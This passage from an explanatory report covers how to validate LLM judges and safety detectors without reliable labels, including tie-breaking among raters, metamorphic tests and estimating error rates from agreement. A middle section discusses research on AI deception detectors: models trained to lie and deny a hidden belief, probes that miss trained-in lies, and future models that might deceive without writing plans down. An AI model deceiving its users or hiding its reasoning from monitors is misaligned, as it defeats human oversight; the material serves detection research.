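Mistral Small also seems to have been a poor detector. As β rises, comments can only switch from "not toxic" to "toxic". If Mistral Small's answers stayed the same, its consistency could rise from 6% to 100% only if at least 94% of the comments switched and it had flagged all of those. It seems to have flagged nearly every comment, and it came first once the assumption made nearly every comment toxic. At β = 0.4, a comment counts as toxic if just one rater in six called it toxic.

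This is good evidence that the ranking of judges can depend on how people break ties, but it doesn't show how often this happens. For the larger study, the researchers also picked toxicity comments that divided raters. Forced choice would probably distort the results less in the company's 10,000 conversations, since most of them are presumably clear.

Guerdan and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 artificial judges, in which they knew the true response sets. When the simulated humans and judges tended to favor the same verdict on items with more than one reasonable answer, every agreement measure selected similarly good judges. When they tended to favor opposite verdicts, agreement with the majority label selected poor judges. Fully specifying the task by including an option for every response set helped a lot. One rating per item then worked as well as three ratings without those options.

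Raters' mistakes mattered less for ranking the judges, so the documentation recommends even quick, noisy response sets for this purpose. But in the simulations, the judges' deviations were unrelated to the raters' mistakes. The researchers also prove that rankings can reverse when the two are related, as they might be if people and LLMs overlook the same reading of a policy.

### Scoring against the distribution of ratings

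A company that already has several forced-choice labels per conversation can score a detector against all of them instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. In *distributional scoring*, the target is the share of raters who chose each verdict, so if 45% chose "violation", the ideal detector outputs a probability of 0.45. This assumes that the split reflects raters' views rather than their mistakes or how they break ties.

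Measuring the split among raters takes many labels. With ten raters and a true share of 45%, the observed share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so observing 30% or 60% would not be unusual.

The choice of distance between two distributions also matters. The popular Kullback–Leibler divergence gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. In the five-judge comparison, one order selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the other selected Mistral Small, even at β = 0, where Claude's decision consistency was 61% and Mistral's was 6%. For datasets that have only forced-choice labels, Guerdan and colleagues' documentation recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the same value in either order.

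A small distance between a detector's output and the human share doesn't guarantee the right decision. At a threshold of 0.5, an output of 0.49 when the human share is 0.51 gives the wrong decision, while an output of 0.95 when the share is 0.55 gives the right one. A company that knows its threshold can measure decision consistency directly. Distances are more useful to someone choosing a detector for many users with different thresholds.

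### Scoring for each rater or group

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models against individual annotators instead of one aggregated label. A detector can be scored against groups of raters in the same way. Suppose it matches 90% of the labels from four fifths of the raters but only 50% of those from the remaining fifth. Its average agreement is 82%, but the smaller group disagrees with half of its verdicts, which the average hides.

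This approach needs enough labels from every person or group to give a stable score. Splitting the 123 people in the smaller part of DICES by age, education and ethnicity at once would leave only a handful in each group. Group scores also assume that the chosen groups are the ones whose views differ.

### Could the detector replace a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether an LLM can stand in for a human annotator. In outline, it works like this:

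1. Set one annotator aside and compare both that person's labels and the LLM's with the labels of the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the person matches the others at least as well as the LLM does, and the share on which the LLM matches them at least as well as the person does. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract the LLM's share from the person's. The LLM wins if the difference is significantly below a margin ε, which gives it some credit for being cheaper.
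4. Repeat this for every annotator. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test needs no answer key, but it treats the other annotators as the standard, so an LLM that shares their mistakes or their tie-breaking habits has an advantage. It can also pass a useless detector when violations are rare. Suppose three annotators correctly label 100 random conversations, two of which are violations. A detector that never flags anything matches the others as well as any annotator does on 98 conversations, while each annotator does at least as well as the detector on all 100. The two rates differ by only 0.02, so with ε at 0.1 the detector beats all three annotators. The company would have to test on a sample with many more violations, or give misses more weight.

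Passing also doesn't guarantee that a detector will filter well. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, decisions based on a single human rating per item differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. A detector that is a fair substitute for one rater could make about as many bad decisions.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks that agreement within the mixed panel isn't meaningfully lower than within the all-human panel. Across 18 LLMs, five prompting methods and 20 datasets, the LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but at the company's prevalence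 of 2%, 100 random conversations would contain only about two violations.

### The filter still has to decide

A deployed filter must either block a conversation or let it through, but it is still useful to record when raters find both verdicts reasonable. The company can then decide contested cases explicitly, by setting a threshold on the response sets. If raters must choose one verdict, the outcome of those cases depends on their habits instead. In the example, 70% of raters find "violation" reasonable, so the company would block the conversation at τ = 0.5 and allow it at τ = 0.75. It might choose a low threshold for advice about overdoses and a high one for tasteless jokes. Data about raters can't determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad it is to block a harmless conversation or to let a harmful one through. The company should therefore state its threshold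 alongside any error rate it reports.

Collecting response sets by asking raters to select everything that "could reasonably apply" may replace differences in tie-breaking with differences in tolerance, because a tolerant rater will call both verdicts reasonable more often than a strict one. The experiments used reconstructed response sets, so they can't show how large this effect is. Raters may also accept both verdicts because they don't know the facts, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

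A company that has already chosen its policy could tell raters to mark a violation whenever that verdict is reasonable. If they comply, *f* becomes 1 and the forced-choice share is the 70% that the company needs. But those labels don't record that 80% find "no violation" reasonable, so a later switch to a more permissive policy could require relabelling. If raters could also answer "maybe", the same labels would work for both policies. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict gives users a similar choice about how to treat the detector's output.

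Another option is to send doubtful cases to people. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank the decisions of a panel of LLM judges by risk, using signs such as disagreement between judges and verdicts that change with the prompt. On a benchmark for spotting fabricated statements, the panel's majority was wrong on 19.4% of all items but 7.9% of the half ranked least risky. Their method looks for verdicts that differ from a single correct label, not for cases with two reasonable verdicts. A human reviewer who receives such a case is also forced to choose one, unless the company has told them how to resolve it.

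## Can test cases be built so that the right answer is known in advance?

The company can build its own test cases instead of having people label existing conversations. The table shows three ways to do this for the chatbot that answers questions about painkillers.

| Construction | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | The chatbot recommends the same dose to two customers, but one of them has mentioned severe liver disease | The verdict changes |
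| Rewording | The chatbot gives the same advice in different words | The verdict stays the same |
| Planted violation | The company builds a version of the chatbot that gives dangerous advice | The detector flags this version more often than the normal one |

Writing a minimal pair takes some expertise, since someone has to know that liver disease makes the dose dangerous. Testing the detector on two wordings of the same advice doesn't require knowing whether the advice is harmful. If the detector flags one wording and passes the other, at least one verdict is wrong.

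Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug. *MTTM* (2023) applied the idea to content moderation, using eleven such relations drawn from a study of 2,000 real messages. Up to 83.9% of the resulting test cases exposed an error in Google's moderation software, up to 82.5% in Huawei's and up to 51% in Baidu's. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a collection of 191 relations for testing language models.

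### The detector that always answers "safe"

A rewording test can show that a detector is faulty, but passing one is only weak evidence that the detector works. A detector that answers "safe" to everything passes every rewording test because its verdict never changes. A minimal pair reveals this fault, because the verdict should change when the liver disease is added but stays the same.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two measurements. *S* is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't change it, and *R* is the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that should change it. A detector that always answers "safe" has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

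Chen and colleagues prove that S, the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, and R, the probability that it changes its verdict after a relevant one, don't limit each other. No edit is both harmless and relevant, so a judge can be constructed with any pair of values. Such a judge is artificial, since it has to recognise which kind of edit it is looking at, and S and R could still be correlated among real judges. But even perfect stability doesn't guarantee any sensitivity to the norm. Averaging S and R doesn't distinguish a detector that always answers "safe" from a coin toss, because both get 0.5.

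R also counts a change in the wrong direction as a success. For example, a detector would succeed on R if it flagged the dose for the healthy customer and passed it for the one with liver disease. Where the company knows both answers, it should count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are right.

Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on the norm that a scientific claim must not go beyond its evidence. If a claim said that a method may improve results in one river basin, an edit could extend the claim to all basins or delete the word "may". Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited confirmed the intended effect for 246 of 288 such edits. The judges graded the sentences, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge at which its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of harmless edits. At those cut-offs, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319.

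The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an R of 0.561. Edits that made a claim broader changed the verdict 38% of the time, and edits that made it more confident changed it 26% of the time. Deleting a hedge like "may" changed it only 21% of the time. Although verdicts rarely changed, the judges may still have noticed the difference, because a judge can give the edited sentence a worse grade without crossing the cut-off.

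The harmless edits needed checking too. The model that wrote them tended to pad sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. In one batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought that 67% had changed in meaning. Filtering out such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether explaining a term more fully changes a claim, and the researchers dropped both kinds of edit that added length. Constructed cases therefore still need human judgment, but on the narrower question of whether an edit matters to the norm, rather than whether a text violates it.

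Judges can do much better when the difference is blatant. In *MTVA-Bench*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made nine pairs of simulated phone calls. The two calls in each pair differ in one defect, such as an agent acting without the caller's consent or claiming success after a failed booking. On four of the pairs, code and an LLM judge together produced all 36 expected labels. On the other five, a second judge's rating of the planted defect changed as intended every time, though some ratings of unrelated qualities changed too. The researchers say these results show that the scoring responds correctly to particular changes, not that it is accurate across the benchmark. Even nine successes on nine randomly chosen pairs would be compatible with a failure rate of more than a quarter.

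### Rewording the policy

With an LLM judge, a tester can reword the policy as well as the conversation. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, propose three principles:

1. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts.
2. Making a policy more lenient should change verdicts, and only from "unsafe" to "safe".
3. Any remaining instability should be concentrated on ambiguous cases.

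The researchers tested four small judges and one frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on records of AI agents' behaviour from two public benchmarks, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. Half of the ASSEBench records were ambiguous, meaning that their human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording of the policy preserved its meaning in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and what to do by default. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the background rate of such changes.

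| Judge | Background changes | Extra changes: new sentence structure | Extra changes: synonyms | Extra changes: exceptions moved to the front | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
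| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The table only weakly supports Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones and cannot tell them apart. The lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those 516 changes went in the right direction, while equivalent rewordings changed at most 10.4% beyond the background rate. Still, 10% is a lot for a company that counts violations, because rewording its policy without changing the meaning could shift its violation rate even if the chatbot stayed the same.

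The researchers also report that 18–43% of all verdict changes under reworded policies were unreasonable, meaning that the case was clear and the rewording was equivalent. They call this an upper bound because moving an exception may change which duty stands out. The share should also be compared with the roughly 30% expected if changes happened at random, since half of the ASSEBench cases were clear and three of the five types of rewording were equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, although rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

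A changed verdict doesn't show whether the original or the new verdict is wrong. In one record, the agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request. A judge wrongly called this unsafe under the original policy and on every rerun, but correctly called it safe when an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy.

A judge can satisfy all three principles and still be inaccurate. Weng and colleagues combine the principles into a score from 0 to 1, which subtracts points for extra changes, changes in the wrong direction and unreasonable changes. Their best judge scored 0.70. A judge that ignored the agent's behaviour, flagging everything under a strict policy and nothing under a lenient one, would score 1. To rule out such a judge, testers need minimal pairs in which the behaviour changes and the policy doesn't.

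### When the construction gives the answer away

Suppose the company writes its own examples of harmful advice and takes the harmless ones from real conversations. If its staff write longer sentences than the chatbot does, a detector can separate the two groups by sentence length and get a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues looked for such giveaways in five public datasets used to validate judges. They trained simple predictors only on surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. In four of the datasets, each item is a pair of responses with one labelled as better. The predictors picked that response 55–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On another dataset, whose labels followed directly from how each response was produced, they were right 99.6% of the time.

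RewardBench, one of the four, tried to prevent this by limiting the length of the better responses. But the rule "choose the shorter response" is right for 59.7% of its pairs, so the limit seems to have reversed the bias instead of removing it. RM-Bench, which includes every pair in three styles, came closest to chance, at 54.7%. These datasets mostly concern which response is better, not which one breaks a rule. A judge that scores 95% on them must be using more than surface features, but one that scores 65% may be using only those.

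Minimal pairs reduce the problem only if the two members differ in just one respect. *SafetyPairs* (2025) contains over 1,500 hand-checked pairs of images that differ only in the feature relevant to safety. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data pairs harmful and legitimate texts on the same topic, to keep the model from flagging every mention of a topic such as chlorine gas. However, the legitimate texts take the viewpoint of a defender or scholar and end with a statement that the content must not give operational detail, so a model could learn to look for that statement instead of judging the intent.

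### SimpleAudit and the model that cannot refuse

Planting violations one at a time is slow, so some researchers alter the AI system itself. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that wants to know which of several chatbots is safest but has no labelled safety test in Norwegian. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, uses one language model as an "auditor" that plays a user and another as a judge that rates the severity of any failure. It converts the ratings to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

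To check the tool, they took three sizes of the model Qwen3.5 and made a second version of each, with its ability to refuse requests removed. They ran every version ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, then applied three tests:

- *Does the score respond to a known difference?* With the larger auditors and judges, the ROC AUC for telling normal models from their altered twins was between 0.89 and 1.00, where guessing would score 0.5.
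- *Does the score mostly depend on the model under test?* The researchers calculated partial η² for each component, which is the variation it explains divided by that variation plus whatever remains unexplained. It was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These are not shares of one total, which is why they add up to more than 1.
- *Is the score stable?* For normal models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9.

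The small gap in the last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because it follows from arithmetic. Leaving out one run of ten moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so a distance of 8.3 points produces a gap of only 0.9. If the runs are independent, an average of ten would typically be about 3 points from the true value, which would still be accurate enough to detect large differences between chatbots.

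Gautam and colleagues say that passing these tests does not prove construct validity, and in particular doesn't show that the score reflects real safety in Norwegian public services. They claim only that the tool responds to the chatbot's behaviour and not mainly to noise or to the tool's own components. The altered models differ from the normal ones in whether they refuse, so a judge that only counted refusals would probably pass the first test as well. Such a judge would give a good score to a chatbot that declines half of all legitimate questions, and would miss one that gives wrong advice about benefits.

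The three tests reject some bad instruments. For example, a judge that always answers "safe" fails the first one. When Gautam and colleagues applied the tests to Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool with 38 scores, some scores passed and others failed because they measured something unrelated to safety or never registered anything. They suggest trying deliberately useless judges next, to see whether the tests reject all of them.

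### Why deception is harder to plant

Advice about painkillers can be dangerous whatever the chatbot believed, but whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker knew or intended, which the statement itself doesn't reveal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers therefore lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They identify three problems.

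Behaviour can mislead people without any strategy behind it. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

Role-play is another problem, because a model that plays a liar isn't necessarily trying to deceive the user. In a scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described itself snapping to attention, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

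Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and count a contradictory answer in another as a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

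This is why instructed or trained-in lying may differ from lying that a model does for its own ends. A model told to lie may just be following instructions, and one trained to lie may do so automatically. Many proposed detectors are *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe trained on instructed lies could detect obedience or role-play and miss a model that deceives for its own ends. Research on human lying also relies heavily on experiments. Of the 41 datasets in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026), 22 have a ground truth that the archive classifies as "clear but non-verifiable".

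Smith and colleagues assess five ways around the difficulty:

| Workaround | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Someone still has to establish what it believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | This is sound for current models, but a future model might deceive without writing its plan down |
| Train a known belief or a habit of lying into a model | The training may produce only a reflex, and the belief still needs checking |
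| Study apparent deception in realistic tasks | There are more possible explanations for the behaviour |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | It might, but nobody can test this without examples of the real thing |

They think all five are worth pursuing but not sufficient. Their argument shows that a detector's results on the available examples, good or bad, are weak evidence about whether it would work on a strategic deceiver, but it doesn't show that deception detectors fail.

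### Liars' Bench and its successors

Most later datasets use the first workaround and define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Liars' Bench, from late 2025, contains both prompted and trained-in lies, and detectors often did little better than chance on it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) questions whether such results mean much. It examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said.

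So they trained 13 models of their own and looked for the belief in each model's written reasoning. One model was supposed to believe secretly that the user is a woman and to deny it when asked. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, the model noted in its reasoning that the user was female and chose the feminine "allée". When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. This is much better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone, because the belief affects what the model does elsewhere.

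The table shows how three detectors did on these models and on ordinary prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and corresponds to a J of 0.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe applied after asking the model "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
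| A classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The training explains only part of the decline. The first and third detectors were already near chance when a prompt produced the secret about gender, so that kind of lie seems hard for them to detect however it arises. Some of the first probe's errors also came from its threshold, since its ROC AUC was still 0.75.

An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which favours such a judge. They note that the problem is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Testers can therefore build only liars they can catch by some means, and a detector's performance on those is weak evidence of how it would perform on liars that nobody can catch.

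Labels are a problem on a larger scale too. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally and then again under pressure, for instance while the model played a company's press officer. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25% of them. Detectors trained on half of the lie types reached an AUC of 0.95 on those types but only 0.70–0.75 on the others. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned the surface features of each scenario, but also that some of the "lies" may have been reflexes or changes of belief, which a detector might have been right not to flag.

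von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the role-play question by definition. For them, a statement is a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suits the character it is playing. Users see the same falsehood either way, so this is a reasonable norm, though a different one from strategic deception. Their 8,916 responses include conspiracy theorists and medieval physicians.

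In the basic version of this dataset, the prompt reveals the answer because every false statement follows an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore also placed true and false statements after the same instruction, and many probes failed. In another test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared two answers, the right number in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would classify the right answer as a lie. Eight earlier probes each failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe passed all three, but von Klinski and colleagues had designed it in response to these failures, so it may still depend on some feature they didn't test.

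*The Point of No Return* (2026) puts models in five situations where deception gives them an advantage, including a bluffing game and the sale of a car, without telling them to lie. A program labels the deceptive moves from the known state of the game. The labels establish that a move was misleading, but not whether the model bluffed because of what its opponent would believe or because players in such games usually bluff. A minimal pair could help distinguish these, applied to the model instead of the detector. If the model still bluffs when its opponent can see its cards, it is probably bluffing out of habit.

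## Can detectors be used to check one another?

Constructed cases show how a detector handles conversations that somebody thought to build, but they supply no labels for the company's 10,000 real conversations. The company can learn more about those at little expense by running several detectors on all of them and comparing the verdicts. The comparison measures how often the detectors agree and, under one strong assumption, also yields each detector's sensitivity and specificity without any correct labels.

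The assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether a conversation is a violation, one detector's mistakes don't help us predict another's. If that holds, any agreement beyond chance must come from whether the conversations are actually violations.

### Three radiologists

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, where several doctors may classify the same patient and nobody knows who is right. Their procedure, *expectation–maximisation* (EM), is a loop:

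1. Guess the truth about each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to calculate how probable it is that each case is positive, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each case in proportion to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted this kind of model to data from three radiologists. Each had read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for a thickened lung lining. None of the three saw it in 1,513 men, all three saw it in 34, and they disagreed about the other 145.

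| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, taking the majority as the truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Missed cases, fitted model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, fitted model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

All three readers look better when scored against the majority vote than they do under the model, because each reader's own vote helps decide the majority. The model's figures for missed cases are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition.

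Step 3 uses these estimates to distinguish cases that a majority vote would treat alike. The probability that a man has thickening is about 27% if only reader 1 saw it, but about 6% if only reader 2 did, because reader 2 raises more false alarms.

### Counting the unknowns

Such a calculation can work only if the verdicts provide enough independent facts to solve for the unknowns. With two detectors, a conversation can get a flag from both, from the first only, from the second only or from neither. The shares of conversations with these four outcomes add up to 1, so they provide three independent facts. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. In general, R detectors provide 2^R − 1 facts about 2R + 1 unknowns.

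| Set-up | Observed proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 3 |
| Two detectors | 3 | 5 |
| Three detectors | 7 | 7 |
| Four detectors | 15 | 9 |
| Two detectors, two populations | 6 | 6 |

Checking two detectors against each other in one population therefore requires additional information. Without it, infinitely many combinations of error rates would fit their verdicts equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran EM on the labels of two LLM classifiers, using starting values from 400 human labels and a model that favored solutions in which the classifiers are accurate.

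The last row of the table is the solution from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), which applies the same two tests in two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three observed proportions but only one unknown, its own prevalence, as long as the tests' error rates are the same in both populations.

In their example, a new skin test for tuberculosis and the standard one had both been used in a school district, where few people had the disease, and in a sanatorium, where most did. The method estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the standard test missed 3.4% of cases and the new one 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the standard test missed 3.0% and the new one 3.3%. The independence assumption is doubtful for two skin tests,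 but it seems to have caused little error here.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) proposes the same method for machine-learning classifiers. The company could compare conversations about medicines with conversations about deliveries. Harmful advice is presumably more common in the first group, as the method requires, but it is probably also harder to recognise there, which would break the assumption of equal error rates. When there is only one population, the paper proposes using a statistical model to split the data in two, but the two parts may not be equally difficult to judge.

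### From covariance to accuracy

The arithmetic for three detectors is short enough to do by hand. The *covariance* of two detectors is the share of conversations that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their verdicts were unrelated:

cov(A, B) = share flagged by both − (share flagged by A × share flagged by B)

Let T be 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant conversation. Detector A flags a compliant conversation with probability 1 − specificity, and a violation with a probability that is higher by exactly J(A). Its chance of flagging is therefore (1 − specificity) + J(A) × T, and the same goes for B. Under conditional independence, the two verdicts vary together only because both depend on T. The variance of T is p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, so

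cov(A, B) = p(1 − p) × J(A) × J(B)

Suppose that p is 0.2 and that detectors A, B and C have J values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Then p(1 − p) is 0.16, and the covariances are

- A and B: 0.16 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0672
- A and C: 0.16 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0560
- B and C: 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0480

The company sees only the results on the right and has to work backwards from them. Multiplying the two covariances that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.0672 × 0.0560 / 0.0480 = 0.0784, which equals p(1 − p) × J(A)². The square root of 0.0784 is 0.28. The same steps give 0.24 for B and 0.20 for C, so the company knows the three J values are in the ratio 7 : 6 : 5.

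To get the values themselves it needs p, which comes from the three detectors' joint behaviour. For each conversation, take each verdict (1 or 0) minus that detector's flag rate, and multiply the three differences. The average of these products equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J(A) × J(B) × J(C), here 0.02016. Dividing by 0.28 × 0.24 × 0.20 leaves

(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)) = 1.5

which gives p = 0.2 and hence J(A) = 0.28 / 0.4 = 0.7. The flag rate supplies the rest. If A flags 24% of conversations, its false alarm rate is 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.10 and its sensitivity is 0.10 + 0.7 = 0.80.

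There is always a second solution that fits the same verdicts equally well, in which 80% of conversations are violations and all three detectors are wrong more often than right. Ruling it out requires prior knowledge. Ba and colleagues, who try the method on LLM judges, choose the solution that agrees with the majority vote.

The calculation is unreliable when violations are rare, even if the assumption holds. At the company's prevalence of 2%, p(1 − p) is 0.0196, so every covariance is about an eighth as large as in the example and random variation can easily exceed it.

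### Nine judges that count as two

Walter and Irwig doubted the independence assumption for doctors, because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. Language models have similar training too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as the correct answer.

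The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an *effective number* of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective number can't rise above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%.

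Choosing models from different companies and asking them to reason step by step did little to make their errors less similar. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli chose many items that divide people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority answers. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It is perhaps fairer to compare this with the human result than with nine. Ten labels per item, drawn at random from the human answers, had an effective number of 5.8, because everyone makes errors on difficult items.

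Correlation from shared difficulty is harmless in many contexts, but here it violates conditional independence, which requires that the detectors' errors be unrelated once we know the true label. Cases with the same true label can still differ in difficulty. If A misses a violation, the violation was probably subtle, so B is more likely to miss it too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less correlation between small models than between the best ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. On a general benchmark where judges pick the better of two responses, the panel had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.51. The table gives the results for 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

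| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 10 | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

A high effective number doesn't make a panel accurate. On the general benchmark, the three frontier judges had an effective number of only 1.41, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The effective number measures how much uncertainty remains in the judges' average error rate, and Hossain and colleagues warn against reading it as the size of a panel that could replace the full one.

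### How shared errors distort the estimate

Return to detectors A, B and C, and let B and C share some of their errors. Say B has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, and C has 0.7 and 0.8. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same compliant conversation 2% of the time, and both would miss the same violation 9% of the time. Suppose the real figures are 5% and 12%. This is an error correlation of about 0.23, well below Kohli's average. The covariance of B and C rises by 0.03, from 0.048 to 0.078, and nothing else changes. The same calculation now gives:

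| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 25% |
| J of detector A | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| J of detector B | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| J of detector C | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The calculation rates A, the best detector, as the worst because it treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy. The mistakes that B and C share therefore raise their estimated accuracy and lower A's. Walter and Irwig point out that this could have happened with the radiologists. Reader 2 may have been less accurate than the others, or may only have seemed so because readers 1 and 3 made the same errors.

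With three detectors, the data would not reveal dependence between their errors, because the model's seven unknowns can fit the seven proportions perfectly. With a fourth detector, there are six more proportions than unknowns, so it is possible to test whether the independence model fits. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may miss real dependence, and that a bad fit can have other causes.

In Kohli's experiment, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the main items, slightly less than the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. On three other datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. Weighting the panel's members better can't help much when most of them make the same mistakes.

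### A stronger model as the answer key

Many developers skip these calculations and treat a stronger model's verdicts as correct. Walter and Irwig describe a similar practice in medicine, where researchers assume that a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with students. If the reference is wrong about a case, developers will count a detector's correct verdict as an error.

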